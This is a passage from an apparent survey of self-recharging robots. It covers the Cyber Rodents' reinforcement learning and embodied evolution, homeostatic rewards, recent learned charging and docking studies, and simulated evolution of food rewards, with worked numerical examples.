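Evolution may not use modules as intended. Godzik repeated an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which a Khepera cleared cylinders from an arena, without recharging. For each wheel and each gripper command, the network had two alternative modules and a pair of units that chose between them at every step. This network scored somewhat higher than a plain one and improved faster. But in the best controllers, the choosing units almost always picked the same module, and the alternative took over for only a step or two. Modularity therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain as its designers might have expected.

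A supervisor avoids some of this by starting with behaviors that already do different things, but it depends on which behaviors the designer puts in the library. Without "go to the light", a robot might have to combine less suitable behaviors to reach the charger, while a library with too many behaviors adds wrong choices that evolution must eliminate. Godzik and colleagues studied how sensitive their controllers were to the available behaviors and how well they generalized. In a later experiment, in which a real robot had to collect rubbish on a limited battery, Godzik could get satisfactory results only with supervisors.

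## Learning to recharge within one robot's lifetime

Urzelai and Floreano's robots changed their own connections as they drove, but the rules for those changes did not depend on how well a robot was doing. In reinforcement learning, the changes depend on reward, so a robot rewarded for each battery it finds can get better at finding them during its lifetime.

In the early 2000s, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe built this kind of learning into the Cyber Rodents, robots that could recharge from batteries lying on the floor.

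### The robot and its battery packs

The project aimed to explain where emotions and rewards come from. Doya treats hunger, thirst and pain as mechanisms that keep an individual alive, and sexual drive and love as ones that help it reproduce. He argues that a robot that behaves exactly as programmed doesn't need anything like emotion, but that the need arises once a robot learns for itself and its performance affects whether people keep it switched on. His team therefore built robots that had to recharge to survive, and that reproduced by copying their parameters to one another over infrared light.

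A Cyber Rodent is 22 cm long, four times as long as a Khepera, and weighs 1.75 kg. Its top speed of 1.3 m/s is about 16 times the Khepera's. In a doctoral thesis from the project, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, Elfwing (2007) lists the robot's sensors as a wide-angle camera, an infrared range sensor, seven infrared proximity sensors, gyros and accelerometers. The robot does all its learning on its own processor, and a separate chip picks out patches of color in the camera image.

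Color mattered because the battery packs carried red, green or blue lights. To recharge, the robot had to find a light, drive up to the pack and latch onto it with a magnetic jaw. The charge flowed through contacts that OIST's *Look Who's Evolving Now* calls "electrode teeth".

The Khepera's charger always stood in the same corner, under the same lamp, so a robot could survive by following a fixed route. Doya's team put the battery packs in random places, where a fixed route is of little use, so a robot that keeps catching them must be reacting to where they are.

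But packs only store energy. Unless somebody or something refills them, the total charge in the arena can only fall, and the robots will eventually run out no matter how well they hunt. If a person refills the packs, the robots are not self-sufficient under the definition used so far, which excludes human help.

### How a robot learned to catch a pack

In Doya's experiment, the robot received a reward when it caught a pack and recharged from it. At first it sent random commands to its wheels. As it associated the rewards with the sensor readings and wheel commands that preceded them, it gradually learned to drive straight to the nearest pack.

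Elfwing describes the learning method that he used for catching packs. It is called Sarsa, and it differs slightly from the Q-learning rule given earlier:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Q-learning corrects its estimate using the best action available in the next situation, while Sarsa uses a′, the action the robot actually takes next. If a robot sometimes fumbles a catch because it is trying something new, Sarsa's estimates reflect those fumbles.

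Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot distinguishes three situations: a pack straight ahead at 30, 20 or 10 cm. It can drive forward, turn left or turn right. Catching a pack earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all estimates start at zero. The robot drives forward three times and catches the pack.

The first two moves bring no reward and lead to situations that the robot still values at zero, so their estimates do not change. The estimate for the last move rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0), so driving forward at 10 cm now has a value of 0.5. On the next successful approach, the move at 20 cm leads to a situation valued at 0.5, so its own value becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225.

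| Value of driving forward | At 30 cm | At 20 cm | At 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one catch | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After two catches | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After three catches | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After very many catches | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After one catch, with a memory of recent moves | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Information about the reward moves back only one step per catch, which is slow if a pack is fifty steps away. Elfwing's version, Sarsa(λ), speeds this up by keeping a fading record of recent moves, so that one catch corrects all of them. The record fades by a factor of γλ per step. The last row of the table uses λ = 0.8, so each move receives 72 percent of the correction given to the move after it.

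A real robot sees battery packs at too many angles and distances to list in a table. Elfwing used tile coding, which covers the range of sensor readings with several overlapping grids, each shifted slightly. The robot stores one number per grid cell and action, and for each action it adds up the numbers for the cells that the current reading falls into. If it catches a pack that was 10 degrees to its left, it also learns something about a pack at 12 degrees.

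The robot also needs a rule for trying new actions. Elfwing's robots chose action a with a probability proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/τ), where the number τ is called the temperature. If driving forward has a value of 0.5 and both turns have a value of 0, the robot drives forward 45 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99 percent of the time at 0.1. A robot whose temperature stays high keeps choosing poor actions after it has found a good method, but if the temperature is too low, it may settle for the first method that works, even if it works poorly.

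### Who chose the learning settings

Numbers such as the learning rate α and the temperature τ are called metaparameters, and they are awkward to set by hand. Elfwing gives an example from his own work. He first concluded that two robots could learn to approach each other only if he forced them to repeat each action for several steps. When he later replaced the learning algorithm and used finer grids, ordinary actions worked well enough, and he called his earlier conclusion premature.

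The project therefore used evolution to set the metaparameters. Each simulated robot inherited its settings, learned for a while, and was then scored on how many packs it caught in a later period. The settings of the best robots passed to the next generation with random changes. Eriksson, Capi and Doya (2003) found suitable settings for simulated foraging this way in *Evolution of meta-parameters in reinforcement learning algorithm*. According to Elfwing, the number of packs in their task changed during learning.

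Elfwing added a richer reward, because a robot that earns something only for catching a pack has to find its first one by luck. The extra reward, called a shaping reward, depends on a function Φ that rates how promising a situation is. For a move from s to s′, the robot receives

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is 0.5 near a pack and 0 far from it, then with γ at 0.9 the shaping reward is 0.45 for approaching and −0.5 for retreating. A robot that drives back and forth therefore loses a little reward on each round trip. The fixed bonus for connecting to a charger, discussed earlier, doesn't prevent robots from collecting reward by repeating the same behavior. In Elfwing's simulations, evolution adjusted the shaping rewards, and the temperature quickly dropped to zero, so the robots always took the action they rated highest. They apparently had little need to explore once the shaping rewards guided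 them well enough.

The robot did learn to recharge, since it started each life unable to catch packs. But evolution over many simulated generations had tuned how fast it learned and what counted as progress, and the designers had chosen to reward catching packs. This weakens the claim that the robot learned to recharge by itself.

### What ran on physical robots

The team evolved the settings in simulation, mostly in a Matlab program that imitated the robots and their arena, and then let physical robots learn with them. Doya says that the evolved settings helped the physical robots learn, but gives no learning time or success rate. Elfwing put his best simulated solutions into two physical Cyber Rodents and says they learned to forage similarly to the simulated robots under the same conditions. In a separate foraging study with one robot, he found no significant difference between hardware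 and simulation.

These results are encouraging for crossing the reality gap, and the transfer may have worked because only settings moved from simulation to the robot. The physical robot still learned its estimates from its own camera and wheels, so it could correct for errors in the simulation, which a Khepera with fixed weights could not do. However, a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two things are equal, especially if it rests on a few slow trials with real hardware.

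Learning time matters more here than in most experiments because every failed attempt to recharge drains the battery. The evolved settings and shaping rewards reduce the number of failures, which partly addresses Wawerla's objection to learning within a lifetime.

### Did the robots live on what they caught?

The most direct evidence is a demonstration by Doya and Uchibe (2005), which Elfwing describes as a sustaining colony of four Cyber Rodents that ran for hours. Each robot learned three basic behaviors by reinforcement, and evolution tuned the supplementary rewards. Elfwing also writes that, to the team's knowledge, the Cyber Rodents were the first autonomous robots to achieve both survival by recharging and evolution by local communication.

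He does not say how many hours, and elsewhere in the thesis he is much more cautious. He calls keeping the internal batteries running for an extended period one of the two biggest obstacles to using his full method on the robots. He says the simplest solution would be to program the recharging in advance, citing the same 2005 work. He considers this less than ideal because robots built to study learning under biological constraints should learn or evolve to maintain their own energy.

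So the robots probably did run on the packs for some hours, but they had learned only how to reach a pack, and a program controlled the recharging itself. That is still more than the Khepera did, since it drew its power through a cable.

In one of Elfwing's experiments, the robots learned their basic behaviors in advance. An evolved network then took the battery level as input, selected which behavior to use, and set how long to recharge once the robot had caught a battery pack. If such a robot went for a pack because its battery was low, that response would have come from evolution. The robot couldn't have learned it from the capture reward, which is the same at any charge.

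The battery level the network read was probably not the robot's real battery charge either. Several virtual robots, each with its own energy level, took turns controlling each physical robot. One battery can't hold several different levels at once, so at least some of them must have been simulated in software, as in the Khepera experiment.

A reporter who visited the Okinawa laboratory for MIT Technology Review's *I, Rodent* (2004) saw robots foraging for fresh batteries while one sat still. "That one is lazy," Doya said. Sitting still uses little charge, so it can be an acceptable policy for a robot with nothing else to do, but the battery will eventually run down.

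Elfwing wrote in 2007 that a second generation of the hardware was under development, with easier monitoring of the internal battery and better control over recharging. OIST later turned to two-wheeled, smartphone-based robots that charge from wireless bases. The group says it is redesigning these for more reliable operation and more efficient energy management. Energy supply seems to have remained a practical problem long after the robots could find a battery pack.

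### Several learners in one body

In the same project, Uchibe and Doya's *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Heterogeneous Modules* tested whether one robot could learn faster if it contained several learners that shared its sensors and wheels. A physical Cyber Rodent had to reach a fixed destination at the center of a field 3 metres square, past four low obstacles and two tall ones that hid the destination from view. Driving to a charger behind furniture poses much the same problem, though the destination in this test was not a battery pack.

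The robot earned 1 for arriving and lost 0.1 for each collision. A trial ended when it arrived or after one minute. Three modules competed to control it:

| Module | What it uses | Time per decision | Does it learn to drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate | The direction of the destination | 0.25 seconds | No, a designer wrote it |
| View-based | The direction of the destination and the nearest obstacle | 0.5 seconds | Yes |
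| Place-based | The robot's estimated position on a grid of the field | 1.2 seconds | Yes |

The innate module drove the robot straight toward the destination, or moved it at random if the destination wasn't visible, without trying to avoid obstacles. Uchibe and Doya included it because a physical robot that starts with purely random actions may damage itself before it learns anything. Before each trial, the robot picked one module at random, with higher odds for modules with higher predicted reward.

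Every module, including those that were not driving, learned from every trial. Uchibe and Doya weighted each experience by the probability that the learning module would have taken the same action, divided by the probability that the driving module would take it. Suppose the view-based module made a turn that it makes with probability 0.5, and the place-based module would have made it with probability 0.1. The turn then counts for 0.1/0.5, or a fifth, in the place-based module's learning. Multiplying these ratios over a whole trial can give very large or very small weights, so they added 0.2 to both probabilities. This changes the fifth to 0.43 and keeps the results stable, but introduces some bias.

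On its own, the view-based module took about 300 trials to do as well as the innate one, and never did better. It avoided obstacles but sometimes lost sight of the destination. The place-based module learned much more slowly but ended up better than the view-based one. When the two were combined, the simpler view-based module in effect steered the robot while the place-based module learned from the resulting movements. The combination matched the innate module after about 150 trials and finished with the best performance.

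The experiment ran for 500 trials of up to a minute each, or as much as eight hours of driving, not counting the trips back to the starting points. Halving the learning time is a large benefit for a battery-powered robot.

Uchibe and Doya also compared a version of the system that ran all modules at the same pace with one that let each module decide at its own speed. Both learned equally fast. The version with separate speeds switched to the quick view-based module wherever no obstacle stood in the way, so it reached the destination a little sooner from some starting points. They concluded that a robot should not always abandon simple methods as it moves to complex ones. A recharging robot could similarly benefit from using a map while the charger is out of sight and a fast reflex once it comes into view.

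### Rewards that depend on the robot's own state

The Cyber Rodent's capture reward did not depend on how much charge the robot had left. Other researchers have made reward depend on the body's state. In Keramati and Gutkin's drive theory, for example, the reward for an action is the amount by which it brings the body closer to an ideal internal state.

Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, proposed a general design for robots with several needs that may conflict. The design represents the robot's goals as a set of drives, keeps their levels comparable, and lets their priorities change during the robot's life. Each drive produces a reward signal that existing methods for learning from several rewards at once can use.

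The learners' values have to be on comparable scales. In an invented example, an energy learner assigns 0.6 to going to the charger and 0.1 to exploring, while a curiosity learner assigns them 0 and 0.4. If the robot adds up the values, charging wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If the robot came to give curiosity twice the priority, exploring would win by 0.9 to 0.6. But if the energy learner expressed its values in percentage points, its preferred action would win nearly every time, however full the battery was.

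Adjustable priorities could help a robot that moves to a place with few chargers, provided the energy drive gains priority before the battery runs out. They could also do harm if a long spell next to a charger led the robot to give energy a low priority. Konidaris and Barto illustrate the design with one experiment, and their abstract does not mention a physical robot. Their work is best read as a proposal for how to build a motivational system.

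Naoto Yoshida and colleagues trained neural networks directly on a homeostatic reward. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) summarizes this 2021 work. The agent received information about the outside world, the position and movement of its body, and its internal state. Its total reward combined the homeostatic reward with a penalty for movement. In these experiments, a simple reward for capturing food did not lead to homeostatic behavior.

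That finding is relevant to the Cyber Rodents, whose reward for catching a pack is a food-capturing reward. An agent that gets the same reward for every meal has no reason to stop eating. Overeating harms a robot less than an animal, because a charging circuit can stop when the battery is full. But the robot still wastes time and energy on packs it doesn't need, and may leave none for others.

The movement penalty can make a robot leave for the charger later the farther it has to go, if the robot weighs each trip by itself. With the battery drive from the earlier example, (1 − h)² at charge h, and a penalty of 0.04 per step, a trip that fills the battery is worthwhile only if (1 − h)² exceeds 0.04 times the distance in steps. Three steps from the charger, the trip is worthwhile below 65 percent charge. Twenty steps away, it is worthwhile only below 11 percent, when a 50-step battery has about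 five steps left. McFarland and Spier's product rule can have the same fault. A learner that looks far enough ahead can avoid it, but only if it loses enough future reward by running flat.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) states that homeostatic learning assumes a "vulnerable" body, one whose internal state becomes harder to restore as it worsens. Such vulnerability could help here. The Khepera lacked it because the robot drove at full strength until its simulated battery was empty. If a robot instead slowed down in proportion to its charge, a trip to the charger would take twice as long at half charge as on a full battery. Waiting would then gradually lengthen the trip, and the learner would get a warning well before the battery ran out.

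A homeostatic learner would do well on the test of whether a robot still seeks charge when charging no longer improves its training score, because removing the reward for work leaves the reward for charging in place. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the designer put the need for charge into the reward.

All of this is limited as evidence about robots. Yoshida's 2021 agents regulated simulated bodies. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi have since applied the approach to robot behavior, in work that *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) cites. But regulating an internal variable is easier than keeping a real battery charged, because a real battery drains unevenly and takes time to fill.

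### Learned charging and docking in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly splits the problem into deciding when to charge and making contact with the charger, and studies one or the other.

Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions*, studied charging decisions for robots that move goods in large warehouses where pallets are stacked in blocks on the floor. A robot can't fetch anything while it is charging. In simulation, flexible learned strategies gave better service times than hand-written charging rules.

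They also varied how much guidance the designers built into the rewards and the available actions. More open-ended designs found good strategies without help, but could take longer to learn and were less stable. Guided designs learned more steadily but showed less potential to generalize. Godzik faced the same choice when he selected behaviors for his supervisors' library, and designers still seem to face it.

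Learning to make contact has drawn more attention. *DVDP* (2025), a system for wheeled robots, learns to steer to a dock from color and depth images. It was trained on 8,000 of 10,000 virtual examples, then on 1,000 of 1,200 real ones recorded with a modified SCOUT Mini, a four-wheeled research robot. Training on virtual scenes first reduced the need for real recordings, which are slow to collect. The designers still divided the approach into two stages, first to a point at a fixed distance from the dock and then to the point of contact.

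Arora, El-Hariry and Olivares-Mendez (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based 6-DoF Maneuvers for Microgravity Intravehicular Docking*, trained a controller for Int-Ball2, a Japanese robot that flies freely inside the International Space Station. The controller has to manage the robot's position and orientation in all three dimensions, with noisy sensors and thrust that doesn't quite match its commands. It docked reliably under varied conditions in a simulation of the Japanese laboratory module.

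*Learning to Dock* (2025) did something similar for underwater vehicles, which dock to charge, transfer data and wait for recovery. In simulation, the vehicle starts at a random position in front of the station and must end up inside it, facing the right way. The study aimed to reduce the loss of performance between simulation and reality, but examined this loss only in a simulator.

| Study | What the system learned | What the designers fixed | Where it ran |
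|---|---|---|---|
| Bischoff and colleagues | When a warehouse robot should charge | The rewards and the available actions | Simulation |
| *DVDP* | How to drive to a dock using camera images | The two points that define the approach | Virtual scenes and recordings from a real robot |
| Arora and colleagues | How a flying robot moves into its dock | The task of docking and its rewards | Simulation |
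| *Learning to Dock* | How an underwater vehicle enters its station | A start in front of the station | Simulation |

None of the three simulation studies tested a physical robot in an unfamiliar place. *DVDP* comes closer, with indoor and outdoor scenes and 200 real examples held back for evaluation. But those examples come from the same collection as the training data and may share its docks, lighting and floors, so they are an easier test than a new building. A harder test would be to set up the trained robot and its dock somewhere new and count how often the robot connects.

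Working robots can use markers and scripts to avoid the problem. The outdoor robot in *Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Coverage and Navigation for Outdoor Robots* (Gargani et al., 2026) returns to its dock when its battery falls to a fixed threshold, and lines itself up with a printed marker there.

Scripts can fail too, and a general-purpose language model controlling the robot may not be able to recover from the failure. *Butter-Bench* (2025) describes a language model controlling a robot through ready-made commands. When the user told the robot to return to its dock, the model confirmed that it was off the dock and issued the docking command, which timed out. The model then checked the battery, which was at 19 percent and not charging. A second docking attempt also failed. The model suggested that the dock might be out of the sensors' view and recommended that a person move the robot closer.

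The robot had access to its battery level and a plausible explanation for the failure, and other commands might have let it drive to a better position and try again. But it lacked a skill that the Cyber Rodent had learned by trial and error, which was to keep changing its approach until its jaw closed on a battery. This is one trace from 2025, so it reveals little about what newer models would do.

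## Evolving rewards and behavior in robot colonies

Doya's team had chosen the Cyber Rodent's reward for catching a battery pack. When evolution tuned the robot's learning, a computer usually scored the candidates and bred from the best. The team also wanted a colony in which the rewards could evolve and robots that kept themselves charged left more offspring, without a computer scoring them.

### Evolution inside a group of robots

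The idea of robots that collect energy, mate and evolve without human help is older than the Cyber Rodents. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, credit it to Husbands and colleagues, who imagined such robots in 1992. Watson and his colleagues at Brandeis University built the first working version, with eight robots.

Embodied evolution is evolution in a population of real robots that evaluate, select and reproduce among themselves, each on its own schedule and without a central computer. Robots cannot build other robots, so a robot reproduces by overwriting some of another robot's control parameters with its own.

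Robot colonies were attractive partly because they could speed up evolution. Maja Mataric and Dave Cliff gave a deliberately exaggerated example in which each controller is tested under every combination of five conditions with four settings each. At 15 seconds per trial, the 1,024 trials take 4.3 hours, so testing 100 controllers in each of 100 generations on one robot would take about five years. Watson and colleagues point out that a hundred robots working in parallel would need 18 days.

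The robots' batteries would not have lasted through a long run. Power cables tangle when several robots share a pen, and charging stations interrupt whatever the robots are doing. So Watson and colleagues supplied power through the floor, which they covered with strips of stainless steel tape connected alternately to the positive and negative poles of a supply. Each robot had four contacts on its underside, three in a triangle and one in the center, an arrangement that touches both poles whichever way the robot faces. Claude Shannon had described the design in an internal Bell Laboratories memo in 1950. Each robot also carried a small rechargeable cell that kept it running during moments of poor contact.

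These robots drew power from the floor wherever they stood, so they never had to recharge, and evolution could not select for energy management.

### An "energy" that was not charge

Each robot kept a number called its energy, which had nothing to do with electrical power, according to a footnote in the paper. It recorded how well the robot was doing at its task of reaching a lamp in the middle of a 130 by 200 cm pen. Reaching the lamp added 127 points, up to a maximum of 255, and then a built-in routine drove the robot to a random place at the edge to start again.

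A robot's energy level controlled its mating. Every so often, a robot broadcast one of its parameters by infrared, which other robots could pick up when their bodies were within about 4 cm. Robots with more energy broadcast more often and accepted parameters from others less often. Each broadcast reduced a robot's energy by one point.

Suppose one robot has an energy of 204, or 80 percent of the maximum, and its neighbor has 51, or 20 percent. At each opportunity, the stronger robot broadcasts with probability 0.8 and the weaker one accepts with probability 0.8, so a parameter passes from strong to weak with probability 0.64. The probability in the other direction is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The stronger robot's parameters therefore spread 16 times as fast as the weaker one's, although neither robot has any information about the other's energy.

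The controller had only four parameters, each a whole number from −8 to 7, which gives 65,536 possible controllers. All four parameters started at zero, so the motors did not run, and the experimenters placed the robots in a tight cluster so that the first broadcasts would reach other robots. Within 20 minutes the group was reaching the lamp four times a minute. Over six runs of 140 minutes, the evolved robots did slightly better than the team's best hand-designed controller. A statistical test put the probability that evolution did better at 0.935, slightly below the usual standard, so it is safer to say that evolution did about as well as the hand design.

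A robot that never comes near another leaves no copies, however well it does its job. Watson and colleagues caution that the resulting pressure to stay near others may interfere with the task. Robots with real batteries would face a sharper conflict, since staying near other robots would leave them less time to find charge.

### Rewards that evolved on three real robots

In Elfwing's experiment, the network that chose between previously learned behaviors evolved, but the rewards stayed as the designers had written them. Uchibe and Doya (2008) also evolved part of the reward in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*.

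The robots had two kinds of rewards. The "extrinsic" rewards were fixed and covered avoiding collisions, recharging from battery packs, and mating by infrared. The "intrinsic" rewards evolved and depended on whether the robot saw a battery pack or another robot. Each robot inherited its intrinsic rewards and learned its own movements.

Uchibe and Doya used a learning method that they describe in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*. The robot tries to collect as much intrinsic reward as possible while keeping the extrinsic rewards within set limits. Adding the two kinds of reward together would have raised the problem of scale that Konidaris and Barto tried to solve for competing drives.

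In an invented example, a robot gets 0.9 points of intrinsic reward and 0.1 battery packs a minute by wandering, and 0.6 points and 0.5 packs a minute by driving toward packs. If it maximizes intrinsic reward alone, it will wander. If it must also collect at least 0.3 packs a minute, wandering is no longer allowed, and it drives toward packs. Uchibe and Doya similarly report that their robots just wandered around without the limits.

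The experiment used three physical Cyber Rodents in a 6 by 5 m field with many battery packs and four obstacles. After about 130 minutes, all three had learned to forage well enough to keep surviving there. The evolved rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots encouraged the robots to approach them.

This is the best evidence in the Cyber Rodent work that physical robots can evolve and learn at the same time while collecting charge, but it is limited. For the first two hours the robots presumably lived on their initial charge and whatever packs they happened to catch, so a slower learner or a smaller battery might have ended the experiment early. More importantly, Uchibe and Doya had written the need for packs into the limits, so evolution found a useful guide toward the packs but did not give the robots their reason to recharge.

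### Twenty individuals in each robot

Three robots are a very small population, and a single bad set of parameters would make up a third of it. Elfwing and his colleagues solved this by letting many individuals share each robot.

In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, published in *Adaptive Behavior* in 2011, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007) combined two earlier lines of work with a form of selection that needed no score. One was mating between robots. The other was the evolution of shaping rewards and learning settings, which they published in 2008. Shaping rewards can speed up learning but don't change the best long-run behavior, so they give evolution less freedom than Uchibe and Doya's intrinsic rewards do.

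Elfwing and Doya (2014) used the same framework and described it in detail in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*. Four robots each hosted 20 individuals, which took turns controlling the robot in random order. Each individual had three turns of 96 seconds, for a lifetime of 288 seconds, and inherited 51 numbers.

| What the inherited numbers set | How many |
|---|---|
| The network that switches between foraging and mating | 5 |
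| The shaping rewards for seeing packs and other robots | 42 |
| The settings of the learning algorithm | 4 |

The robots did not inherit any skills, so each one had to learn to catch battery packs, approach other robots and wait for them. Every robot received the same basic reward of +1 for catching a pack and +1 for a successful mating.

Each individual had its own simulated charge, which fell at every step and rose with every pack. An individual whose charge reached zero died and lost its remaining turns. When two robots faced each other at close range and both were ready, they exchanged their numbers by infrared. Each individual then had a chance of producing two offspring in its own robot that rose in proportion to its charge. At the end of a generation, each robot randomly selected 20 of the offspring born in it.

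For example, if the 20 individuals in a robot produce 400 offspring, each offspring has a one in 20 chance of surviving. An individual with 24 offspring will have 1.2 survivors on average, and one with 16 will have 0.8. Although nobody measures or compares the individuals' performance, the scheme favors those that keep a high charge and meet many partners, because they have more offspring in the random draw.

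Elfwing and colleagues compared this method with ordinary centralized selection in simulation, then transferred the resulting solutions to two real robots. Doya and Taniguchi (2019), in *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, report that 40 generations in simulation produced distinct reward functions for seeing a battery pack and for seeing another robot. The robots evolved in a simulated arena where each captured pack immediately reappeared in a new random place and the colony could not run out of energy.

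### Food or mates

In the 2014 study, Elfwing and Doya ran this scheme in simulation for 1,000 generations, because running hundreds of generations on real robots was not feasible. They ran ten colonies at each of seven densities, with 4 to 16 battery packs in a 2.5 m square arena.

When an individual saw a pack and another robot's tail-lamp at the same time, it could either take the pack or follow the tail-lamp and wait for the other robot to turn around, which had to happen before they could mate. The five-number network determined the choice from the individual's charge and its distances to the pack, the tail-lamp and any visible face.

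Suppose, with invented weights, that the network adds the robot's charge (from 0 to 1), 0.3 times the closeness of the pack and 0.2 times the closeness of the tail-lamp, then subtracts 0.8 because no face is visible. The robot waits for a mate if the total is above zero. With the tail-lamp at a closeness of 0.5, the robot waits if its charge is above 43 percent when the pack is nearby (0.9), or above 67 percent when the pack is far away (0.1).

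Elfwing and Doya classified individuals by this threshold, averaged over many combinations of distances. "Foragers" had a threshold at or very near full charge, so they almost always took the pack. "Trackers" waited if their charge was high enough. Of the 70 colonies, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 consisted mainly of trackers, and 9 contained separate groups of both. They found no effect from the number of packs in the arena.

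The best colony was mixed at four of the seven densities. The table shows the clearest case, which evolved with only four packs.

| | Foragers | Trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical charge above which they wait for a mate | 100% | 40% |
| Share of life spent foraging | 77.5% | 57.6% |
| Share of life spent waiting | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| Average charge when mating | 81% | 77% |
| Matings per life in a colony of their own kind | About 10 | About 13 |

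Trackers spent a quarter less time foraging, but their charge was only 4 points lower. Energy was apparently easy to get even with four packs, which may explain why pack density had so little effect.

The two strategies could coexist because each mating gives an individual two chances to reproduce. One depends on its own charge and the other on its partner's, since the partner's robot also receives its numbers. The expected number of offspring is therefore roughly

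offspring ≈ matings × (own charge + partner's charge)

For a colony of foragers this gives 10 × (0.81 + 0.81), or 16.2, and for a colony of trackers 13 × (0.77 + 0.77), or 20.0. The simulated averages were 16.2 and 19.7. A lone forager among trackers mates nearly as often as they do, because they follow it, and it has more charge at each mating. Its total is about 20.5, slightly higher than its neighbors'. As foragers become common, fewer individuals wait for them and the advantage disappears.

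Elfwing and Doya checked this by mixing the two types in fixed proportions and running each mixture 100 times. The types did equally well when about 25 percent of the robots were foragers. Elfwing and Doya describe foragers as parasitic because they rely on the others to do the waiting. The split also depended on how rarely breeding mixed the parents' strategies. The five network numbers sat next to each other at the start of the string and the chance of swapping was 10 percent, so only 0.8 percent of offspring had a mixture. More frequent swapping might have blended the two types into one.

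The foragers reveal more about self-maintenance than the mating does. Nearly half of the colonies settled on a strategy in which individuals took a battery pack whatever their own charge, so low charge was not what prompted them to return. When only a pack was visible, every individual in nearly every colony went for it, regardless of charge. Packs appeared everywhere and a visit took little time, so a robot lost almost nothing by recharging constantly.

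Given the same view, trackers wait when their charge is high and forage when it is low, so their choice depends on their state. One colony contained "weak trackers", which waited only when their charge was high and a pack was close. This comes close to accounting for distance, but only for a visible pack within 2 m. This rule evolved in the network, while the skills it switched between were learned.

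### Evolution without a task

Elfwing's colonies still learned from rewards that the designers had attached to battery packs and mating. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) describes a broader shift in the field, from using a few robots to search for a controller faster to letting large groups keep adapting while they operate. Bredeche and colleagues had already proposed a minimal method of this kind, called mEDEA, which has no reward, score or task.

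In mEDEA, a robot drives around for a fixed lifetime and broadcasts its controller's parameters to any robot within range. It also stores the parameters it receives. At the end of its lifetime, it deletes its own set, picks one of the stored sets at random, changes it slightly, and starts again with that. A robot that has received nothing stays idle until another one passes by.

Parameters that bring a robot close to many others end up in more memories and are more likely to be picked. A robot that runs out of charge halfway through its life meets roughly half as many others, so it has roughly half as many chances to pass on its parameters. Recharging would help it, but only because a longer life brings more meetings. The method worked in simulation, including after abrupt changes in the environment, and researchers also ran it on 20 small wheeled robots called e-pucks.

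Applied to recharging, mEDEA is close to Floreano and Mondada's proposal to drop the fitness function. But a robot that stayed on its charger forever would spread few copies of its genome, because it would meet few other robots. If all the robots shared one charger, though, it would be the best place to meet, and evolution might well produce a crowd that stays there and does nothing else.

*Embodied Artificial Evolution* (2012) sets a stricter standard, under which reproduction must create new physical objects and death must remove them. None of these colonies meets it. The robots' bodies stay in use and only their software is replaced, so a controller that wears out the motors leaves them worn for later controllers.

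### Food rewards from birth and death

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) tested in simulation what happens when the designers also leave out the reward for food. Their agents are circles that push themselves around a flat arena and eat by touching food. Each agent has an energy level that plays the same part as a Cyber Rodent's battery.

An agent gains 1 unit of energy per food item and loses a little at every step, more if it moves harder. The probability of dying rises with age and with low energy, and the probability of having a child rises with energy. A child starts next to its parent, takes 40 percent of the parent's energy, and inherits two numbers that define its reward:

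reward = w_food × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement)

Both numbers start near zero, so the first agents have almost no reason to eat. Each child's numbers differ slightly from its parent's, with an occasional large jump. A newborn starts with a random network for controlling movement, rather than inheriting its parent's, and learns by reinforcement to collect whatever its inherited numbers make rewarding.

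The simulation ran for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, with roughly 130 to 150 agents alive at a time. In all five runs the reward for food became clearly positive, and most of the final values were above 4. This supports the idea that survival and reproduction alone can produce a drive to take in energy, since the designers made agents die without food but did not tell them that food was good.

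The reward for movement was less consistent. In three runs it became slightly negative, as Kanagawa and Doya expected, which saves energy by discouraging movement. In the other two it became strongly positive. They suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns, which would otherwise have no signal to learn from until they bumped into food. The same reward would make adults that have already learned to forage waste energy. A reward that changed with age might work better, but each agent's reward was fixed for life.

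The designers still had to set the cost of living, and the colony could tolerate only small changes from the values they chose. They ran ten colonies at each of several settings for about a million steps.

| Change to the energy costs | Colonies that died out |
|---|---|
| None (the chosen settings) | 0 of 10 |
| Fixed cost per step 50% higher | 3 of 10 |
| Fixed cost per step doubled | 9 of 10 |
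| Cost of movement 50% higher | 5 of 10 |
| Cost of movement doubled | 10 of 10 |

The food reward also rarely grew large when food was too easy to find. In a smaller arena with the same food supply, agents ate more than four times as much per step, and an agent that finds food wherever it goes doesn't need to learn to look for it. Evolution thus produced a strong reward for energy only in a fairly narrow range, where energy was scarce enough to matter but not so scarce that the colony died before the reward evolved. A physical colony would have to stay inside that range from the start, and each extinction would leave its owners with robots with flat batteries, whereas a simulated extinction only uses computer time.

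Kanagawa and Doya also added poor food, which gave less energy than normal food, and poisonous food, which took energy away. The reward for poor food evolved to be negative in some runs and positive in others. The reward for poisonous food evolved to be positive in most runs, although smaller than the reward for normal food. Agents in those runs still survived because there was enough normal food.

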